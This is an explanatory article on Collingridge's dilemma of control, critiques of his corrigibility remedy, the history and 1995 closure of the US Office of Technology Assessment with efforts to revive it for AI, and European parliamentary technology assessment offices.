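# The Collingridge dilemma, technology assessment and general-purpose AI

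## What did David Collingridge argue, and what remedy did he propose?

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem about when to control a technology. While a technology is new, a society could change it cheaply, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people, firms and other technologies depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, set out the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control.

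Governments were already trying to foresee such harms. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, meant to inform public decisions, and the US Congress had founded an office for it in 1972, eight years before the book. Assessment before release, also called ex ante assessment, is done before a technology goes into general use. The dilemma is most directly a problem for this early assessment. Writers on AI policy now cite it when they argue about general-purpose AI, meaning AI models, such as large language models, that can do many different tasks and that firms can build into many products. Collingridge's argument concerns effects on society, and assessing those is a separate activity from testing how a model behaves.

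### The dilemma of control

To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them and be able to change it. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Marvin Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes Collingridge's summary that early in a technology's life, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to warrant control, and that later, control has become "costly and slow". Collingridge called the early difficulty the prediction horn of the dilemma and the late one the control horn.

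His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but it could not have foreseen the polluted air, the lead in petrol, the drain on oil reserves or the new patterns of social life. These effects are now obvious but very hard to undo.

People at the time did notice some harm from motor vehicles. The UK Parliament's *Damage to crops by dust from motor* records that in 1906 a rural council in Devon complained that dust from motor vehicles was damaging crops and making the roads dangerous. The government passed the complaint to a Royal Commission on Motor Cars. Any farmer could see the dust, but the commission could not ask about leaded petrol because it did not exist yet.

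The dilemma describes a loose tendency. Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". A minister who accepts the argument still has no test for whether a technology is nearer the stage when its effects are hard to predict or the stage when it is hard to control.

### Why he gave up on better forecasts

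Most attempts to escape the dilemma try to solve the problem of prediction. The standard method in decision theory is to list each option's possible outcomes, give each outcome a probability and a value, and choose the option with the best average. In the Bayesian version, the probabilities may be degrees of belief, which the decision maker revises as evidence comes in. Collingridge thought the method hopeless for new technologies because nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. He called this situation decision under ignorance. The planners of 1908, for example, never considered lead poisoning from exhaust fumes, so they gave it no probability.

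Collingridge drew here on the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never prove a theory and make progress by exposing theories to tests they might fail. Collingridge extended this fallibilism from theories to decisions. Audley Genus and Andy Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he opposed the "justificationist" model, on which a decision is rational only if its makers can fully justify it. David Sanford Horner, who makes the same case against justification, identifies the logical difficulty that full information exists only about the past, while every choice is about the future. In practice, officials who must justify a decision in full also have a strong reason to play down whatever they don't know.

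If any decision may be mistaken, and nobody can say in advance which ones are, it makes sense to ask how bad each mistake would be. This reasoning led Collingridge to focus on the control side of the dilemma. He looked for ways to keep a technology changeable long enough for people to learn what was wrong with it.

### What makes a decision corrigible

He called this quality corrigibility, meaning how quickly and cheaply people can find a mistaken decision and put it right. AI safety researchers use the word differently. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026), for instance, describes it as a system's disposition to tolerate or even assist correction by its operators. Collingridge's corrigibility is instead a property of decisions, and of the technologies that people commit to by making them.

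Four quantities determine how corrigible a decision is. Monitoring cost is what people spend to notice that something has gone wrong. Error cost is the harm the mistake does while it lasts. Response time is how long the correction takes, and control cost is the cost of the remedy. A decision is highly corrigible when all four are low.

Where nobody knows the control cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, since a society loses less by abandoning them. He wanted several technical options kept alive so that no country came to rely on one. He favoured systems made of many small units over those made of a few very large ones, and technologies for which a wrong choice makes little difference to the final pay-off. He also wanted monitoring to continue for as long as anyone could still argue about a technology, even one already in wide use.

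Collingridge treated ease of correction, ease of control and open options as descriptions of the same policy. He acknowledged that flexibility is generally expensive.

### What stands in the way

The best-known obstacle is entrenchment, which happens when other technologies, investments and habits grow up around a technology. A city that has laid out its suburbs, shops and fuel stations for the car cannot change the car without changing them too.

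Once rival firms or countries all assume that one technology is the future, they compete to build the best version of it and stop exploring alternatives. They also become less able to criticize it, because expressing doubt looks like falling behind.

Collingridge found a subtler trap in energy planning, which he called the hedging circle. Planners fear a shortage of electricity more than a surplus, so they forecast demand generously and build to match. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, which seems to confirm the forecast. Another large power station then seems cautious, while energy saving or a decentralised supply seems risky. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* gives an example of a generous forecast. The US Energy Information Administration anticipated 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the country had 98. This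 case illustrates only the inflated forecast and not the rest of the circle, because most of the forecast plants were never built.

Collingridge thought that technical experts tend to be optimistic and to serve the narrow needs of the governments and large organisations that commission them. Secrecy rules shield their claims, and some interests can afford far more expertise than others. A single authority can also dominate a field. Genus and Stirling recall the "Kehoe problem", named after the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a wrong threshold for safe exposure. Unlike in 1908, people knew to ask about lead, but they relied on one man for the answer. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates. His remedy was to have institutions that could put the disagreement to use, rather than to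 search for neutral experts.

The last obstacle is scale, the subject of his later book *The Management of Scale* (1992). He looked for long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure, and found them in nuclear power, the US space shuttle, big irrigation schemes in developing countries and system-built tower blocks. Such projects may be cheap to run if all goes well, but a mistaken decision takes years and an enormous amount of money to put right.

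### What flexibility costs, and Croy's objection

Engineers have a good reason to build big, because larger plants cost less per unit of capacity. In a typical example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a plant that makes a million widgets costs $1 million, and a plant twice the size costs about $1.6 million. Two small plants would cost $2 million, but the extra $0.4 million buys the option to build one first and then decide whether to build the second.

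To see when such a purchase makes sense, suppose a country must choose between one large plant and a set of small units that do the same job. The small units cost 100 more from the start. The table gives the losses if the technology turns out to be a mistake.

| If the choice is wrong | Large plant | Small units |
|---|---|---|
| Harm while the mistake lasts | 30 a year for 10 years = 300 | 30 a year for 2 years = 60 |
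| Cost of replacement | 200 | 20 |
| Total | 500 | 80 |

The 30 a year is the error cost, the 10 or 2 years are the response time, and the cost of replacement is the control cost. Monitoring costs the same either way, so it can be left out. If *p* is the chance that the choice is wrong, the expected loss is 500*p* for the large plant and 100 + 80*p* for the small units. The small units have the lower expected loss when 420*p* is more than 100, or when *p* is above about 24%.

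Croy's objection is that someone has to decide whether *p* is above or below 24%, while Collingridge's whole case rests on the claim that nobody can do this early on. The decision maker also needs to know how bad the unforeseen harm will be, because the threshold would fall to about 10% if the harm were 100 a year and rise to about 38% if it were 10 a year. Croy argues that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it or of the damage. Knowing that mistakes will happen doesn't justify any particular level of spending on correction, because the mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial.

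He makes a similar objection to keeping options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, he argues, and the number left is always practically infinite. The important thing is to keep the desirable ones, and identifying them takes foresight. Speed also sometimes matters more than flexibility, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

Collingridge had an answer of sorts, in a passage that Croy quotes. He describes a controller who must choose which of two systems to steer through unpredictable surroundings. The controller cannot compare the pay-offs, since these depend on the surroundings, and can choose only on the basis of what is known about the two systems. Flexibility is therefore "to be judged from the system itself".

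This reply partly succeeds. In the invented example, an engineer could work out from the designs how long each plant takes to replace, what the replacement costs, and the extra 100 at the start, all without forecasting social effects. The engineer can therefore say which option is more flexible, and if that option costs nothing extra, its flexibility is enough reason to choose it. But the designs don't include *p* or the 30 a year. They also don't fully determine the response time, because part of it is the time people need to notice a harm they were not looking for. The reply therefore leaves open whether flexibility is worth 100.

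Collingridge could rely on past experience. Genus and Stirling note that, on his approach, the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may come from a class of similar decisions, even when nobody has experience operating the technology in question. If half of all large, capital-heavy projects of some kind have gone badly, a planner has grounds to think that *p* is above 24% without knowing how the next one will fail. This seems sensible, but it is also a crude forecast, so it grants the main thing Croy asked for. Engineers who design for flexibility work in much this way. In the MIT lecture *Drivers of Flexibility*, Richard de Neufville starts from the observation that the forecast is always wrong, but still holds that flexibility is worth having under some conditions and undesirable under others.

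Croy's proposal is milder than Collingridge's. He would require only that some of the options under development be corrigible, not that every technology be. Liebert and Schmidt similarly worry that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously could end the development of new technologies. Croy also rejects the choice between knowing nothing about a technology's effects and knowing them too late. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car, which was then new, because they had lived with cars for most of a century. Most technologies fall somewhere between these two cases.

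### Which risks people have managed to control

In the UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, reviewed some forty years of experience with technological risks. For each risk, he asked how much people knew about it and how much power they had to act. Collingridge had relied on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s, and in Parson's view, managing such risks has gone better since then than the dilemma would suggest.

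The largest group of successes involves new technologies that do harm in familiar ways. Parson rejects Collingridge's assumption that when a technology is new, its risks are unknown as well. Many risks come from flows of energy and material that scientists already understand, such as fuel burned, pollutants emitted and waste left behind. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements," he writes. By the same reasoning, an engineer can estimate how much electricity a data centre will draw without understanding the AI model that runs in it. Control still tends to come late, but it does come. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road, for example, and cut their emissions afterwards. The delay does no lasting damage so long as the environment can recover and nothing collapses in the meantime.

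Parson also counts as successes some complex systems in which failures would be rare but terrible, such as civil aviation and nuclear power. Knowledge is poor because there are too few serious accidents to learn much from, but control is strong because operators are few and competent, engineers build in several layers of safety, and hardly anyone opposes strict rules. Parson cites estimates of no deaths from radiation at Three Mile Island in 1979, and of about 35 early deaths and 4,000 later ones from Chernobyl in 1986, the worst case. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone.

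Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the strongest example of his dilemma, so this result is awkward for his argument, but it does not refute it. Parson himself lists nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons as unresolved problems, and a good safety record does not make a reactor any cheaper to abandon.

The remaining possible successes concern extreme risks from scientific research: recombinant DNA in the 1970s, experiments that make dangerous flu viruses spread more easily, and the fear that a particle collider might set off a runaway reaction. People knew even less about these risks, but public funders could halt or shape the work, and the researchers formed small, close communities. Parson concedes that humanity may simply have been lucky.

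Outcomes have been worse when the mechanism of harm was itself newly discovered. Smog from car exhausts, the thinning of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons, and the build-up of pesticides in animals all came to light after the products were in wide use. Scientists needed time to agree, and the industries concerned had an incentive to prolong the debate. Parson concludes that a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than the newness of the technology does.

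Risks that depend on how people respond to a technology are hard too. Parson's examples include the effect of smartphones on driving and on adolescents. Even a simple improvement such as better fuel economy leads people to drive more, which can undo up to a third of the saving. Collingridge's argument fits these cases best, since nobody can observe the response until people are using the technology. Rules aimed at the technology itself may also fail to target the harm, because the same technology has both harmful and beneficial uses.

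The hardest technologies to handle are those that nobody can define well. Parson puts artificial intelligence in this group, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Each name covers many activities with different risks, so a law written around the name will restrict some harmless activities and miss some dangerous ones. For such technologies, Parson recommends earlier controls, adopted on weaker evidence, that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn. This is close to Collingridge's remedy, applied to the rules as well as to the technology. It raises Croy's question again, because early controls have drawbacks and nobody knows how much control is worth them.

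### The neglected half of the book

Collingridge's remedy leaves open political questions that calculation could not settle. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but Genus and Stirling object that he did not explain who counts as affected or how those people could prevail against stronger interests. Later approaches made more progress on this problem but did not solve it. One of them, constructive technology assessment, follows the bargaining among firms, regulators and critics while a technology takes shape. Collingridge's preference for small, reversible steps is also poorly suited to climate change, which seems to call for large, urgent ones.

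Few people who cite Collingridge discuss these difficulties. Genus and Stirling reviewed how his work is used in the literature on responsible innovation, a movement in research policy that asks scientists and funders to anticipate the effects of their work and respond to public concerns. They found that writers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his arguments. The more detailed accounts discuss corrigibility but mostly omit the hedging circle, dogmatic experts, competition and the drawbacks of scale. Recent work on AI also treats him briefly. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) states the dilemma in a sentence before turning to the slowness of legal institutions, while *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that Collingridge never thought the dilemma insurmountable.

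## What did the US Office of Technology Assessment do, and why did Congress close it?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was the US Congress's attempt to deal with what Collingridge later called the prediction horn. For just over two decades, its staff assessed technologies for congressional committees. Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Members have tried several times since to bring it back, most recently in October 2026, and artificial intelligence is now one of their main reasons.

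### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the 1960s many of the government's scientific advisers answered to the president, and members of Congress distrusted the advice they were getting. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. In the House debate of 1972, Representative Chuck Mosher said Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history last updated in 2020, records both complaints and quotes Peter Blair, who wrote a book about OTA. Blair noted that many people saw the office's creation as part of an effort by Congress to reassert itself against President Nixon. The founders therefore wanted to counter the president's power as well as get better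 forecasts.

In the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, Congress told the office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. These impacts could be physical, biological, economic, social or political. The office was also to trace cause and effect where it could, compare different ways of reaching the same goal, and identify where more research was needed. Lawmakers were to treat its findings as one factor in their decisions. The office had no power to regulate or delay a product, and Congress barred it from running laboratories or test facilities.

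### One assessment from start to finish

Only a committee chair, OTA's governing board, or OTA's director after consulting the board could request a study, so an ordinary member of Congress could not commission one. A chair could also submit a request on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of the committee. Twelve legislators had votes on the board, three from the majority party and three from the minority party in each chamber.

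The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) is a good example of how a study ran. It covered programmable automation, meaning robots, computer-controlled machine tools, and software for designing products and managing factories. The project grew out of a 1981 public workshop on robotics. The Joint Economic Committee, two Senate committees and a House subcommittee on labour standards asked for the full assessment.

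A project staff of five did the work, with help from several contractors. They held workshops on the technology, the industry and the labour market, and commissioned 18 case studies and a survey of training programmes. The 24-member advisory panel included managers from IBM and Lockheed, the president of an automation company, officials of the car workers' and machinists' unions, professors, and a vice president of a brokerage firm. Harley Shaiken of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sat on the panel and also worked on the study as a contractor. Outside reviewers and contributors included union economists and an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency.

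The panel advised OTA but did not have to agree with the report, for which OTA took full responsibility. The last chapter set out policy options. OTA normally left the choice among options to Congress, but this report's summary called it "essential" that government, schools and industry begin to plan for the long-term effects on jobs.

OTA published a background paper in February 1982, a technical memorandum in March 1983 and the full report in April 1984, more than two years after the workshop. Long waits were common, and participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University recalled that reports could take 18 months or more. Over its lifetime, OTA produced about 750 products, including full assessments, background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings. Its budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to a peak of $21.3 million in 1995, and from 1985 Congress capped its staff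 at 143, not counting contractors.

### How well it foresaw the automated factory

The 1984 report is a useful test of OTA's foresight because firms could use programmable automation across an unusually broad range of industries. The analysts expected no massive change in national employment during the 1980s, because the machines were still immature and relatively few firms would use them. But they called the potential long-term effect on the number and kind of jobs "enormous". In the chapter *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, they added that significant national unemployment need not follow even in the 1990s.

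They expected the harm to be concentrated in metalworking regions around the Great Lakes and in the Middle Atlantic states. Demand would rise for engineers, technicians and repair mechanics, and fall for machine operators, labourers and clerks. People who lost production jobs would find few openings at robot manufacturers. Factories with no production workers would remain a remote possibility for at least 10 to 15 years.

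The forecast was less definite about skills. Work would often shift from manual to mental tasks. Some jobs would need less judgement, while others would need knowledge of several trades. Much depended on how managers divided the work. For example, a welder who did only spot welding was easier to replace than one who also did other tasks.

OTA also gave reasons not to rely too heavily on these forecasts. Engineers estimated job losses by counting the tasks a machine could take over, while economists modelled how much labour and equipment each industry bought. OTA thought both methods had shortcomings and that the available data could show only the direction of change. OTA also assumed a strong economy.

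The economy was strong, and the near-term forecast held. US unemployment fell from 7.5% in 1984 to 5.3% in 1989, while manufacturing employment stayed at roughly 18 million. But this is weak evidence of foresight, because OTA itself said that changes in demand affect employment far more than technology does, so growth could have hidden a good deal of displacement. The long-term forecast is even harder to judge. Manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in 2010, but import competition played a large part in that decline, and OTA had not said how large its "enormous" potential change might be or when it might happen.

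The forecast about who would lose work looks more accurate. In a later report on displaced workers, the Office of Technology Assessment found that changes in trade and technology were displacing millions of people, and singled out routine manual and mental work, particularly in manufacturing. This finding matches the occupations named in 1984, but it comes from the same office and does not separate the effect of automation from that of trade.

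The market forecasts were worse. In its chapter on suppliers, *Programmable Automation Industries*, OTA reported that industry analysts thought annual sales might rise from under $5 billion to between $20 billion and $30 billion by 1990, which implies growth of at least 26% a year. The research firm Predicasts expected a little over 15% a year. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little put 1982 sales at more than $24 billion, already within the range other analysts gave for 1990, apparently because it counted many more kinds of equipment. OTA warned readers that published estimates varied enormously. Without an agreed definition of the market, nobody could have said whether the forecast came true.

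This is only one of about 750 OTA products, so it can't show how good the others were. It also dealt with an easier problem than the one Collingridge had in mind. Computer-controlled machine tools dated from the 1950s, and robots had been available since the 1960s, so OTA could send people into factories to see what the machines were doing.

### The missile-defence dispute

OTA took years to earn a reputation for fairness, according to Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). By 1977 the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members also had their own aides working inside it. After that, the board gave up its say over who joined the staff and who sat on advisory panels. John Gibbons took over as director in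 1979 and treated keeping OTA clear of party quarrels as one of his main tasks.

In 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Gibbons had three analysts review it. They commended it and advised him not to withdraw it, and OTA refused the request.

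The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the missile programme and of disclosing highly sensitive information. It reported that experts from the programme's own office and from Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's technical accuracy. It also described Gibbons's three reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence, a complaint with some merit, since Gibbons had picked them himself. Yet in the same paper Heritage praised OTA's independence and found its quality controls, as a whole, as careful as those of Congress's other agencies.

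OTA's supporters and critics never agreed on whether it was partisan. In 1988, an Associated Press headline called OTA a "nonpartisan player", while Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking its work on missile defence as "pernicious and distorted". Representative Rush Holt said in 2016 that OTA had simply reported that the technology would not work as claimed. A president's supporters are likely to think an office is partisan if it reports that a weapon he favours will not work, even if its analysis is sound.

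Richard Sclove, writing for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, made a more general criticism. He argued that OTA sometimes gave the impression that policy analysis can be objective, and so obscured the value judgements that go into framing a study. The automation report contains an example. It treated boredom and stress on the factory floor as one of its three main themes, a reasonable choice that required a value judgement as well as data.

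### The closure in 1995

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in November 1994 and set out to shrink the government, starting with Congress. *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed* (Cahlink, 2019) attributes OTA's end partly to the conservative wave led by the new House Speaker, Newt Gingrich. The House did not formally appoint members to OTA's board in the new Congress.

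Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, argued that OTA duplicated the work of two other congressional agencies. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions on every subject, and the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), audits federal programmes. Packard conceded that OTA had "good, solid professionals" and had done a good job. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists, and that the other agencies were already busy and faced cuts of their own.

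Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed a compromise that would have moved most of OTA into the Congressional Research Service, cutting 50 of its 190 jobs and reducing its budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Research Service gives conflicting accounts of what happened to the proposal. It quotes a Senate committee as reporting that the House adopted an amendment transferring OTA's functions, but later says the amendment to transfer funds and staff "was not passed". The Senate committee is probably right about the House vote, because it was describing a bill that had just come from the House. Both statements could be true if the House adopted the transfer but the final law left it out. The Senate committee objected to the transfer, arguing that it would harm the Research Service.

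Congress gave OTA $3.6 million to shut down. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board.

### Why this office?

The official reason for closing OTA, that it duplicated other agencies' work, is weak. The agencies did sometimes study the same subjects. In 1982, GAO reported on workers displaced by automation, but it found no recent comprehensive study of what happened to them and relied on a private study of 44 typesetters in New York. OTA was soon filling such gaps with its own case studies. After the closure, Congress also spent years paying GAO to learn how to do technology assessments, which would have been unnecessary if GAO had already been doing them.

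The most frequent complaint about OTA was probably that it was slow, and its supporters said so too. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, said that reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. OTA tried to inform Congress sooner through briefings, testimony and short papers, although in its early years critics had complained that it wrote too many short analyses. Slowness can't explain why Congress closed OTA when it did, because OTA had been slow for years while its budget grew.

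The timing also makes perceived bias less likely to have been the main cause. The missile-defence dispute was eleven years old by 1995, and OTA's inflation-adjusted funding had peaked only in 1992. Perceived bias may still have mattered more than the floor speeches suggest. According to a 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, the most significant reason Republicans opposed reviving OTA was the belief that it had been biased.

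Budget cutting explains the timing, but not why Congress closed OTA and kept GAO and the Research Service. Goldman's explanation is that too few members ever used the office. This is plausible, since the rules on requests gave most members no direct way to commission a study, and some critics had complained that OTA served mainly its own board. OTA had defenders in both parties, including Inouye, Houghton and Henry Hyde, but not enough of them. The most likely explanation is that the new majority wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own spending, and that few members would miss OTA.

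Goldman draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice influences decision-makers only if it is relevant to them, technically credible, and fair in their eyes, and that improving one of these usually weakens the others. OTA seems to have given up some relevance to gain trust. Panels of people who disagreed and several rounds of review helped it win that trust, but they also took time, and a report that arrives after the vote is of little use to a legislator.

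### What replaced it

Congress gave GAO up to $500,000 for a trial assessment in its 2002 budget. GAO chose biometric technologies for border control, consulted 35 outside experts and published the result in November 2002. The House later rejected a proposal to spend $30 million on a technology assessment centre within GAO, and the agency completed only 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020. In 2019 it set up an office for science and technology with 49 staff, and planned to expand it to as many as 140, about the size of OTA. GAO has since assessed generative AI, and its 2025 report covered the technology's environmental and human effects.

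As of 2020, GAO was doing this work under instructions attached to annual budgets, with no specific authority in law. The proposed Tech FUTURES Act, described in the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026), would write GAO's science and technology office into law. The commission also proposes an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor in its *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026). The National Academy of Public Administration had recommended such an adviser in 2019, in a study that did not evaluate reopening OTA. Michael McCord, a member of the study's panel, noted that Congress had consistently chosen not to reopen OTA for 25 years and doubted that there was enough support to sustain it.

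Other people still want a separate office. Tudor (2026), in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, suggests reviving OTA for the age of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) warns against leaving Congress to learn about a technology from "a salesman", much as Bartlett complained in 1963. In *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, the federation argues that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes and that the Research Service has to cover every subject before Congress.

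### The bill of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, introduced H.R. 10946, a bill to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. The sponsors' announcement, Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), lists AI first among the technologies that Congress needs help with.

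Its sponsors seem to have studied the old complaints. According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Research Service to avoid repeating their work. It could also borrow scientists and engineers from universities, industry and research groups for up to a year. Two weeks is far too short for the panel and outside review that the automation report went through. The Federation of American Scientists expects the office to offer longer assessments as well, but members of Congress may judge it mostly by its quick answers, which will have had less checking.

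The bill specifies no funding. The latest request that Will found was for $6 million, in a letter from Takano, Beyer and Casten (2025) about the 2026 budget. The House had approved the same amount for 2020, but the final law left it out. OTA's first budget, $2 million in 1974, was worth $8.6 million in 2019 prices, so $6 million would be less than the old office started with.

Getting members to use the office is a separate problem. The 2019 version of the bill would have let any member request an assessment, according to the American Institute of Physics summary *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*. That would have removed one of the more likely causes of the low demand Goldman describes, but a staff much smaller than OTA's could soon have had more requests than it could handle.

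Neither that version nor the next one became law. The 2023 House bill drew 11 Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans, and AIP lists no action on it after its introduction. Obernolte's support is therefore an advance. But when Will reported on the new bill on 2 November, Congress had about two months left to pass it. If it doesn't pass in that time, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January 2027.

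## How have European parliaments assessed technology, including AI?

France founded a parliamentary office for technology assessment in 1983, eleven years after the US Congress founded OTA. By 1990 Denmark, the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Parliament had followed. Most of these offices still operate, three decades after Congress stopped funding OTA, so they have had to deal with general-purpose AI.

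### Who does the work

The French office, OPECST, is a committee of 18 deputies and 18 senators who act as rapporteurs for its reports. Other legislators probably find a report by their colleagues harder to ignore, but elections can disrupt the office's work. At an OPECST (2024) meeting, its president, Stéphane Piednoir, said that the dissolution of the National Assembly that June had abruptly interrupted its work by ending the mandates of half its members.

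Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, hires outside researchers. A research institute in Karlsruhe has run the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) since 1990. The Bundestag first gave the institute a time-limited contract and deliberately kept the office outside its administration and close to existing research. Legislators choose the topics. In 2026 the party groups and committees made about 50 proposals, and TAB reports that the research committee approved three full projects and nine shorter studies.

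The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, is part of parliament and writes short briefings for members. The European Parliament's office, STOA, began in March 1987 as an 18-month trial and became permanent in September 1988. According to EPTA's *Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Europe*, a guide from about 2012 that the offices wrote about themselves, a panel of members selects STOA's projects and outside contractors carry them out. Any member may propose a project, unlike at OTA. The Dutch Rathenau Instituut, founded in 1986, is independent and advises parliament, but it also works for ministries and tries to inform public debate.

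The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network, which links them, began in 1990. *Cross-European Technology Assessment* credits the initiative to Lord Kennet, who chaired POST's advisory board. Members hold an annual conference and can run joint studies.

### Experts, citizens and designers

TAB staff typically commission reports from outside specialists, weigh them and set out options for the Bundestag. They are trying to overcome the dilemma's prediction problem directly, so Collingridge's objection to forecasting fully applies to their work.

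The Danish Board of Technology (DBT) used a broader definition of expertise, which included users, consumers and lay people. It also distinguished studying a technology's effects from testing the technology itself, writing in its chapter of the EPTA guide that assessing "the functionality of actual technologies is not the task of DBT".

Its best-known method was the consensus conference, which it adapted from American panels of doctors who judged medical treatments. The first Danish one, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Richard Sclove, the critic of OTA, described the procedure in the 1990s. The Board advertised in local newspapers for volunteers, who each sent a one-page letter about themselves. It received 100 to 200 replies and picked about 15 people who roughly reflected the Danish population and had no special knowledge of the subject or stake in it. They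 spent two weekends studying the topic and writing their own questions. The Board then found scientists, ethicists and interest groups to answer these questions. At a public meeting lasting several days, the panel questioned the experts, withdrew to write its report and presented it to the press. The experts could correct factual errors but could not change the conclusions.

Sclove attributes several decisions by the Danish parliament to the conferences of the late 1980s. The parliament left genetically modified animals out of the state's first biotechnology research programme, limited genetic screening by employers and insurers, and banned the irradiation of food other than dry spices. It is hard to know how much the conferences influenced these decisions, since a parliament already wary of gene technology might have done the same without them.

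The animal decision still illustrates well how participation can help with the dilemma. Fifteen lay people can say what they would object to even if the technology worked as planned, and parliament can act on those objections easily while hardly anyone has invested in the technology. They can't foresee an unknown mechanism of harm any better than a biologist can, and acting on their objections means giving up whatever benefits the research would have brought.

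Genus and Stirling report the criticism that public engagement has stayed marginal, while the people who direct research make the key commitments elsewhere, often earlier.

Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers developed in the 1980s, tries to influence those commitments. The assessors bring designers together with future users and likely critics while the product is unfinished. They find out what each group expects, take the objections back to the designers, and repeat the exercise as the design changes. The Danish Board did something close to this around 2011 in a project to involve employees in developing welfare technology. People learn in small steps before entrenchment sets in, so the method doesn't need one good forecast at the start. But it works only if the developers let outsiders take part, and it will miss any harm that appears only when millions of people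 use the product.

### Influence on debate and on law

A European research project called TAMI, which ended in 2003, studied the effects of technology assessment. It distinguished between raising knowledge, forming attitudes and prompting action, and it counted the first two as real effects even when no law followed. This is reasonable, since a legislator who understands a subject better may vote differently years later. But a change in attitudes is much harder to check than a change in the law, which makes this standard convenient for the assessors, who made up much of the project team. The later PACITA project, which the Danish Board coordinated, mainly aimed to build up technology assessment across Europe, so it offers less evidence about influence.

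This evidence supports an effect on debate more strongly than an effect on law. The Danish decisions of the 1980s are among the few cases in which a specific vote followed a specific assessment. Evaluators have also judged offices by their part in public debate. In its annual report for 2023, the Rathenau Instituut (2024) says its evaluation committee urged it to be less modest, take positions in public and "make even more impact".

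Several offices, including TAB, were temporary at first and had to pass an evaluation to become permanent. ITAS, the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB, once wrote that all the European offices had since become an established part of how parliaments take advice and make decisions, but since 2012 this has no longer been true of every office.

### How Denmark closed its board

Denmark set up its board for a limited period in 1986 and made it permanent in 1995. It abolished the public board on 20 June 2012, and a private non-profit foundation with no standing public grant took over the work the same day. The foundation depends on income from paid projects and expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million) a year.

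According to the Board, members of parliament valued its work but had less and less use for it. Danish politics had been split for ten years into left and right blocs that seldom cooperated, and demand for independent assessments fell. Requests for parliamentary hearings had dropped sharply over the previous five years. An organisation explaining its own closure has an incentive to blame politicians, and this account explains the weak demand better than it explains why the closure came when it did. Still, it closely resembles what happened to OTA, which also had a good reputation but too few members of Congress who would miss it.

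The foundation also had to protect its independence from the clients who now paid for each project, and it planned rules to do so. It is still active, but EPTA's *Organisational rules* now list it as an associate member, with no vote in the network it helped to found. The Flemish and Italian offices, both full members in 2012, are no longer listed.

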